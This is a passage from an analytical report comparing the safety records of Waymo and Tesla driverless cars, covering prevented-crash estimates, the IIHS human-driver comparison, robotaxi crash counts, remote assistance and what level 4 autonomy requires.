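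But the re-simulation may also have been wrong. If all five simulated airbag-level crashes were false alarms, only the two real ones would remain, a rate of 0.33 per million miles, close to the 0.30 that driverless cars in Phoenix recorded. The ordinary crash record would then have predicted the outcome better than the counterfactual method did. That would mean Waymo's operators prevented no airbag-level crash in 6.1 million miles, which is hard to believe, because one of them took over as a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign in front of the car. The later driverless record can't rule it out, though, because those cars ran different software.

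The comparison gives some reassurance that the re-simulation did not badly undercount prevented crashes, which is the more dangerous kind of error. If it had missed many of them and the software had barely improved, the driverless cars would have crashed more often than the estimate implied, but they crashed less often. Large improvements in the software could still have hidden a moderate undercount in 2019, so the comparison is stronger evidence of how safe Waymo's cars turned out to be than of how accurate its simulator was.

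Waymo could run a cleaner test when it opens in a new city by publishing an estimate from the final supervised months, with the software version and number of miles, and then reporting results from the first driverless months on the same streets. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, 2 million driverless miles would produce about 15 contacts, enough to reveal an error of a factor of two. Waymo still has the data for this. Of its 89 police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024, 25 happened under supervision, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. But Waymo reports mileage only for cars with no human driver, so outsiders can't turn those 25 crashes into a rate, let alone add the crashes that the supervisors prevented.

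### The IIHS comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars have 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, than the human benchmark. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently used a different method to check the general claim that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal crash reports from all companies testing or running level 4 cars. They removed duplicates, crashes on private property, crashes where a human was driving, and events that did not amount to crashes, which left 736. They then judged from the descriptions whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. When no two of the three researchers agreed, all three discussed the case. They answered yes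 or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these police-reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a plausible range of 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles.

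The researchers' judgements about which crashes were reportable seem to match what happened. The federal reports mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded as reportable, 42% of those coded as maybe reportable and 16% of the rest. The study counted every maybe as reportable, which raised Waymo's crash rate. The roads match less well. Both sets of data exclude motorways, but nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and the human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other surrounding areas. The study also found that Waymo had 81% fewer crashes with an injury. Some of that difference arises because about half of the driverless Waymos in these crashes had nobody inside.

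The 68% figure is good evidence that driverless Waymo cars crash less than people do on the streets where they operate. It doesn't test the 2019 estimate, because the service could have been safe even if that estimate was far too high or somewhat too low. Teoh and colleagues note that their result is close to a 2017 finding that Google's cars crashed 64% less than human drivers. Google's cars had test drivers then, so the 64% describes the software and driver together, while the 68% describes the software alone. The similarity therefore doesn't show that the test drivers made no difference.

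The federal reports contain a small sign that supervisors made a difference. The automated car struck the other vehicle in 17 of the 105 police-reportable crashes of driverless Waymo and Cruise cars, but in only 1 of 41 crashes of cars with a driver inside and no remote operator. We would expect this if supervisors can stop their own car from hitting things but can't stop others from hitting it. The evidence is weaker if we add 12 crashes in which the car had both an in-car driver and a remote operator, which makes the count 4 of 53. The supervised cars also came from several companies, so the two groups may differ in more than supervision.

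### Tesla's robotaxis with monitors on board

Tesla doesn't publish a count of prevented crashes for its customers' cars or its robotaxis. In February 2026, Reeves noted in AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* that Tesla wasn't known to share disengagement rates even for its San Francisco Bay Area rides, where an employee sits in the driver's seat and uses FSD. So there is no prediction from Tesla's supervised miles to check against the record of its driverless cars.

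They do give a minimum, since the unsupervised crash rate can't be lower than the realised rate minus any crashes that humans caused by taking control.

For months, people outside Tesla knew little about those crashes because the company redacted its descriptions of them. Reeves guessed who was at fault in the first nine from the speeds and points of impact. Once the details were public, Reeves reviewed all 17 incidents from roughly the first 2 million miles of the Austin service (*Teslapologetics*, AGI Friday, 2026).

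| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the stopped robotaxi | 6 |
| Another vehicle hit the robotaxi from behind as it crept into a junction | 1 |
| The robotaxi touched a pole, a kerb or a tow truck at walking pace | 3 |
| The robotaxi hit a trailer hitch, a chain, a reversing car, a pothole or a dog, at 6 to 27 mph | 5 |
| A remote driver steered the robotaxi into a fence or a construction barrier | 2 |

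Reeves judged five or six of these to be the robotaxi's fault, depending on whether the pothole counts. That is one every 330,000 to 400,000 miles. Reeves estimated the rate for human drivers at one every 100,000 to 500,000 miles. Reeves concluded that Tesla's cars were probably at least as good as human drivers and clearly worse than Waymo's, but said the data were too few to be sure.

The conclusion depends on how often the monitors intervened. In February Reeves assumed that they never intervened in real time. If that is right, the 17 incidents are effectively a driverless record. If the monitors stopped the car even once every 400,000 miles just before it caused a crash, the robotaxis' at-fault rate without them would have been about double the one Reeves calculated. Reeves later found letters from the companies to Senator Markey indicating that nobody was watching Tesla's cars remotely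 in real time, but the letters don't show how often the person in the front seat acted.

Excluding the two crashes in which a remote driver was in control, Tesla reported 15 incidents in 2 million miles, or a minimum of 7.5 per million. Because the count is so small, the true minimum could be as low as 4.2. The 7.5 figure is close to the 7.4 contacts per million miles for driverless Waymos, but Tesla's service began after the federal reporting threshold rose. Tesla would probably have had to report more incidents under the older rule.

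The mileage is uncertain too. For the first six months, Reeves's lowest estimate was about 136,000 miles, while a crowd-sourced tracker's inferred total was 456,000. Reeves got the lower figure by assuming that Tesla's published mileage included California, but later dropped that assumption.

Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, compared one robotaxi crash every 57,000 miles with Tesla's figure for the average driver, one minor collision every 229,000 miles. But many of the robotaxi incidents fell below Tesla's 8 km/h threshold for a minor collision, so the fourfold gap is probably too large. Correcting it would require the impact data.

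### Tesla's driverless miles

Tesla began taking the monitors out of its robotaxis on January 22, 2026. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that the monitors at first rode in a following car, and that Tesla later relied on occasional remote control. The first "unsupervised" miles may therefore have been supervised from the following car.

*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that Tesla's AI chief told investors on July 22 that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". The total reached a million on September 3. According to Motorhead, the newest federal reports, which cover the period to the end of September, include 24 crashes of driverless robotaxis. There were three a month from May to July, so several had happened by the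 time Tesla made its July claim. Tesla might reasonably call some of them minor, but it didn't define "notable". Dow disputes the claim with 17 incidents from government documents, which are weaker evidence because they date from the earlier period with monitors.

Motorhead puts the driverless mileage at nearly 2 million by the end of September and argues that crashes have been growing faster than miles, with nine in August and six in September. Tesla's own announcements don't show this. If the fleet drove at a steady pace between July 22 and September 3, it had covered about 500,000 miles by the end of July, with nine crashes, and drove about 1.5 million more in August and September, with 15. The rate fell from roughly 18 to 10 crashes per million miles, though with counts this small the fall may be chance.

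Over the whole period, the driverless cars had about 12 crashes per million miles, or 10.5 without the three crashes in which a remote driver was at the controls. As expected, both rates are above the floor of 7.5 from the monitored cars. Comparing 10.5 with 7.5 suggests that the monitors prevented about three crashes in ten, but the counts are so small that the true share could be anything from none to two-thirds. The driverless cars also ran later software and served more cities, so the monitors may not be the only reason the rates differ.

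Most of these crashes were presumably minor. Motorhead mentions one driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. At Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, there would be one or two in 2 million miles, so the injury record is still too small to tell the companies apart.

The 10 million "autonomous" miles that Tesla announced on December 2 could change that, but they may include supervised rides and, as Kothari notes, testing before the service opened. If all 10 million were driverless, the fleet must have driven about 8 million of them in October and November. With 1,300 cars, that is about 100 miles per car per day, which a robotaxi could manage, but the fleet was smaller for part of that time. If the total includes the monitored miles in Austin and the supervised miles in California, they account for at least 3 million of it.

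If all 10 million miles were driverless, they would be enough for a first real comparison with human drivers. People driving Teslas by hand on town streets have roughly 0.8 major collisions per million miles, or about eight in 10 million. A driverless fleet with the same collision rate would have three or fewer only about 4% of the time, so three or fewer would be good evidence that the robotaxis were better.

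The federal reports for October and November will show how many airbags went off, but not how many miles the cars drove. California's mileage reports won't provide that number, because most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida. Unless Tesla separates its driverless miles from its other miles, analysts won't be able to calculate a reliable crash rate.

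## What level 4 requires beyond a low rate of prevented crashes

A company could prove that its driver-assist system would rarely crash without supervision and still not have a level 4 car. SAE's levels describe who is responsible for what, and a supervising driver does several jobs besides preventing crashes.

### The objection from design intent

If owners drove a billion miles with FSD without having or preventing a crash, it would still be a level 2 system, because Tesla designed it for a driver who supervises. Tesla makes this point in its European dossier, quoting SAE's standard, under which a level "expresses the design intention for the feature". Tesla adds that a system may be able to handle complex city streets and still be level 2. On this view, no crash rate can turn level 2 into level 4, and it makes no sense to measure how far apart they are.

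In November 2026, Tesla's fine print still required the 93-year-old in one of its advertisements to watch the road, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. Nobody is expected to take over in the Cybercab, which went into commercial service on September 3, according to *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Tesla's robotaxis run a modified version of FSD, according to Motorhead, so closely related software is level 2 in one car and meant to drive alone in another.

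The objection is right about the label, since SAE's definitions would not stop a company from building a dangerous level 4 car. But before a maker removes the supervisor, it has to judge how often the car would crash without one, and the unsupervised crash rate is an estimate of that. Part of the confusion comes from people using the levels to describe how well a car drives, which the levels don't measure. In May 2026, for example, Reeves wrote in AGI Friday that the newest FSD was effectively between levels 3 and 4, while accepting that it was legally level 2.

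### What else the supervisor was doing

A car without a supervisor has to detect its own faults, and those it misses are more dangerous than those it detects. If a camera fails on a motorway today, the car shows a warning, the driver takes over, and the log records a takeover. Re-simulation can't determine whether that takeover prevented a crash, because a replay with working equipment doesn't show what the faulty car would have done.

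Engineers can test how a car handles faults by causing them on purpose. Suppose cameras fail five times per million miles. A fleet would have to drive 60 million miles to record 300 failures, but a team on a closed track could cut the signal 300 times in a few weeks. If the car noticed and stopped safely every time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1% on the share of failures it would mishandle, or 0.05 mishandled failures per million miles. That result covers only the kinds of fault the engineers thought of, in the conditions they tried.

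Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes another safeguard, a separate AI system in the car that checks every path the driving software proposes and blocks any that exceeds physical limits, breaks traffic law or risks a collision. This checker does part of the supervising driver's job, so its vetoes are the closest equivalent to takeovers in a driverless car, and their frequency would be worth publishing. The checker also needs accurate information about the road. If it relied on the same faulty camera as the driving software, it would approve a path through an obstacle that neither had detected.

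After noticing a fault, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition. Most of the public evidence that cars can do this describes how they are designed to behave. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Markey that if nobody answers a request for remote help, one of Aurora's driverless trucks would do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo and the robotaxi company Zoox gave similar assurances, but none of the three companies said how often its vehicles stop this way or where. Waymo has built a tool for moving a stopped car from the lane of a high-speed road onto the shoulder, so it presumably expects cars to sometimes stop in the lane.

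Before it removes the supervising driver, a company can trigger stops at random points on trips and record whether the car reaches a car park or a shoulder, or just stops in its lane. Once the cars are driverless, it can report the number of stops per million miles, and where each one happened and how long it lasted. California's new immobilisation reports should provide some of this data.

Level 4 cars also have to recognise the edge of their operational design domain. Reeves noted on Manifold that Tesla's monitors in Austin moved back to the driver's seat for highway trips and in bad weather. People were therefore making that judgement for the car. Highways are easy to exclude because the car can check its position against a map, but rain that gets heavier during a trip is harder. If a driver takes over as the rain gets heavier, re-simulation will not count the takeover as a prevented crash,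 since nothing would have gone wrong in the next few seconds.

A video that traders discussed on Manifold in early 2026 shows a similar case without a driver. A Tesla robotaxi with no supervisor on board drove into a construction zone and made its way through by moving backwards and forwards between large vehicles while the passenger called support. The passenger says in the video that the car ignored a worker signalling it not to enter, though the written description calls the gestures unclear. The car hit nothing. If a driver had taken over at the entrance, an analyst would have counted no prevented crash, perhaps rightly, but the car may have entered an area it should have stayed out of.

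To test this, the company needs a record of conditions that doesn't come from the car. It could match trips against weather station data and roadworks permits, then count how often the car detected that it had left its domain, how long detection took, and how often the car stopped driving in conditions within its domain.

Finally, drivers keep traffic moving. Reeves describes a Tesla that stops in an intersection, "afraid to proceed", until the driver nudges it, and gives this as one reason not to sleep at the wheel. If a system froze like this once every 500 miles, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each driving 100 miles a day, would have 200 freezes a day. At five minutes each, they would block roads for a total of almost 17 hours a day, and some would delay ambulances. The rate of prevented crashes could still be low, because a car that stops whenever it is unsure seldom hits anything.

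The takeovers that an analyst discards as harmless can show how often the car would get stuck without a driver. Someone has to sort them by whether the car would have moved off by itself within, say, 30 seconds. A re-simulation of a few seconds is too short to show this, so the company would have to let some stopped cars sit, on quiet roads or a test track, and time them.

### Remote assistants and remote drivers

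When the driver's seat is empty, staff in an office may take on some of these jobs. The miles still count as driverless, so their help is a kind of hidden takeover. SAE distinguishes a remote assistant, who gives the car information or suggestions, from a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates it. When Senator Markey asked seven companies in February 2026 which kind they used, Tesla and Waymo gave quite different answers.

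| | Tesla (March 2026) | Waymo (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual help | Advice, a new path, or a short low-speed nudge | Advice, which the car may reject |
| Can staff drive the car? | Yes, as a last resort | No |
| Limits on moving it remotely | They take control at 2 mph or less, from a standstill, and may then drive at up to 10 mph | One tool moves a stopped car a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to clear a lane |
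| Use so far | "Rare cases" | The tool had never been used outside training |

Neither arrangement looks like a hidden safety driver who watches the road. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, which drove over 4 million miles a week. That is about 340 miles per hour of an assistant's work, or 17 cars per assistant if the cars average 20 mph. Nobody could supervise 17 cars at once, and advice that takes seconds to arrive can't prevent a collision. But the assistants could still help often. If each request took a minute, they could answer one for about every six miles the fleet drove.

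Nobody outside the companies knows how often their cars request remote assistance. All seven refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve the vast majority before an assistant replies. That is reasonable, but Waymo could still publish how often, per million miles, an assistant's advice changed what the car did and how often the car blocked traffic while waiting.

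Advice from remote assistants can also do harm. Every company assured Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, but federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant. The car was driving itself throughout, so a log of takeovers would not include the error.

Motorhead counts five crashes in which a person was driving a Tesla robotaxi remotely, three of them since the monitors began to leave the cars in January 2026. In the barricade crash that month, a monitor on board had asked for help with navigation, and the remote driver took control while the car was stopped, according to the *NHTSA SGO crash report*. In the Houston crash in May, a car had stopped on a dead-end street, and the remote operator, trying to get it out, drove onto a grassy slope and into a hidden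 tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026).

Crash reports include only the remote interventions that ended in a collision, so Electrek's remark that every one of them did is true by definition. Tesla doesn't say how many ended without a crash, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for its remote drivers. By Motorhead's count, more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describe no remote driver at the controls.

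In the crashes described here, the cars were standing still when a human took over and caused the collision. The takeovers didn't prevent crashes, so the counterfactual intervention rate would miss the software's failure, which was getting stuck. An analyst judging the software should count the stalls but not these collisions, while one judging the robotaxi service should count both. The analyst has to read the crash descriptions to tell whether the software or a human caused a collision, because Tesla reported all five crashes with its automated system "verified engaged", and two of the reports didn't record a remote operator in the field meant for it.

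Motorhead accepts that remote driving doesn't rule out level 4, since the standard requires the car to reach a safe stop without a human but allows people to help afterwards. Remotely moving a stopped car out of a car park is like sending a tow truck. But if a car regularly stops in fast traffic and relies on a remote driver to get it out, a human is handling part of the fallback.

### A button that brakes and a button that asks

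Reeves distinguishes a button that brakes the car at once from one that asks it to stop when it safely can. The same distinction applies to remote staff, because it depends on whether a person watching the road can intervene in real time.

For example, suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 25 mph when a child steps out 25 metres ahead, and the software doesn't detect the child. The monitor presses a button one second later. If the button applies the brakes hard, the car stops about 5 metres short of the child. The monitor is then a supervisor, and pressing the button belongs in the count of takeovers. If the button only requests a stop, the car may slow gently because the software still hasn't detected the child, and it then hits the child at about 19 mph. A monitor with this kind of button can end the trip but can't make up for the software's mistake.

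The distinction doesn't show whether the car needed the monitor, which only the prevented-crash rate or a driverless record can show. Applying the distinction also requires facts that only the company has. Reeves wanted Tesla to disclose whether its monitors had a kill switch, whether the switch worked in real time, and whether anyone was supervising remotely. The letters to Markey answer only the last question.

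### Waymo's "false summit"

Tesla plans to improve a supervised system until the supervisor has nothing left to do, and it takes the same approach in each city. *Tesla Earnings Call Offers Self Driving Updates, Similar Predictions* (Templeton, 2025) reports that new robotaxi services were to run with a safety driver for the first three months and then without one.

In August 2026 Waymo called this kind of path a mistake, writing in the last of its ten lessons that "simply improving a driver-assist system (L2) for full autonomy is a false summit". Waymo holds that a system can reach level 4 safely only if it is built for level 4 from the start and drives with no human in the car. Its reason is that driverless operation reveals situations that human supervisors or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". Waymo didn't name Tesla, but Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*,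 points out that the description fits FSD.

The claim that supervisors smooth over a system's problems is well supported, since drivers who take over early or nudge a frozen car hide what would have happened next. It is much less clear that a system has to be built for level 4 from the start. Waymo's own cars drove nearly all of their first 20 million miles with supervisors, so it can't object to supervised testing itself. Its post doesn't compare a purpose-built system with an upgraded one, and Waymo has an interest in the claim because it competes with Tesla for passengers. Waymo also had to rely on supervised driving and simulation when it decided to start driving without supervisors, because it had no driverless miles yet.

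Tesla has an advantage in finding rare hazards, which Waymo leaves out of its argument. A hazard that occurs once every 100 million miles would have come up about 100 times in the 10 billion miles that owners have driven with FSD, and two or three times in Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. FSD's cameras could have recorded the hazard even if the driver obscured how the encounter would have ended. Driverless miles are still better for learning what the car does when nobody intervenes.

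Tesla's robotaxis have since driven nearly 2 million miles without monitors, so developing driver assistance has led to driverless cars, though not yet to ones like Waymo's. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes Tesla's service as having small areas, low-speed routes and few highways.

The two companies could settle part of the dispute with their own records. Each could check how many incidents from its first driverless months in a city resembled ones its supervisors had already handled there. If nearly all did, supervised driving had prepared the system well for driving without a supervisor. If a large share were new, Waymo would be right that supervision hides the problems that matter, and a low prevented-crash rate would be a poor reason to remove the driver.

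### From a falling rate to a date

Templeton noted in October 2025 that Elon Musk had not met any of his dates for unsupervised driving in more than eight years. According to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Musk önvezető álma még mindig nagyon messze van*, Musk said in April 2026 that customers' cars would have it in the fourth quarter of that year at the earliest, and that the roughly four million Teslas with the older Hardware 3 computer could not run it. That October, Tesla's AI chief pushed the date back to the second quarter of 2027.

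A falling crash rate gives only a rough forecast when the crash counts are small. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a year and has 40 crashes in one year and 20 in the next, counting both those that happened and those the supervising driver prevented. If the rate keeps halving every year, it will reach 2 per million miles in a little over three years. But the true fall could be between 15% and 71%, so the wait could be from two to 15 years.

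Real data add a second unknown, the share of critical takeovers that prevented a major collision. Miles per critical takeover on the FSD Community Tracker rose about fivefold in the year to June 2026, but without that share we can't tell how much further FSD has to improve to match a person driving a Tesla by hand.

| Critical takeovers that prevented a major collision | Further improvement needed | Time at fivefold a year |
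|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9 times | 5 months |
| 1 in 100 | 19 times | 22 months |
| 1 in 20 | 95 times | 34 months |

These times also assume that improvement continues at the pace of a single year, when most of the gain came with one new version. Progress may slow as the common errors disappear. Suppose a system crashes 50 times per million miles without supervision. Ten common faults cause 40 of those crashes, and 1,000 rare faults, each causing one crash every 100 million miles, cause the other 10. Fixing the common faults cuts the rate fivefold, to 10. Another fivefold cut would bring it to 2, but the remaining faults are so rare that engineers will seldom see the same one twice. Software that learns from driving data may improve on rare situations along with common ones, so a plateau isn't inevitable, but early progress would look the same either way.

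A company can also meet its target date for unsupervised driving by narrowing the domain where its cars may do it. Tesla's target for 2027 is for owners to add their cars to its managed robotaxi fleet, so a car would drive unsupervised only where the robotaxis already run. A trend in prevented crashes measured on all the roads that owners use doesn't predict when FSD will be safe in those zones. It also doesn't predict when the car will handle a failed camera or a sudden storm, because the rate of prevented crashes doesn't measure those abilities.

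Tesla came close to meeting one recent target. In October 2025 it said it would remove the safety drivers in parts of Austin by the end of the year, and it began to do so on January 22. According to Templeton, Musk also said the drivers would stay until Tesla believed it was safe to remove them. Such a condition is more useful than a date if the company publishes the crash rate and failure tests that would satisfy it.
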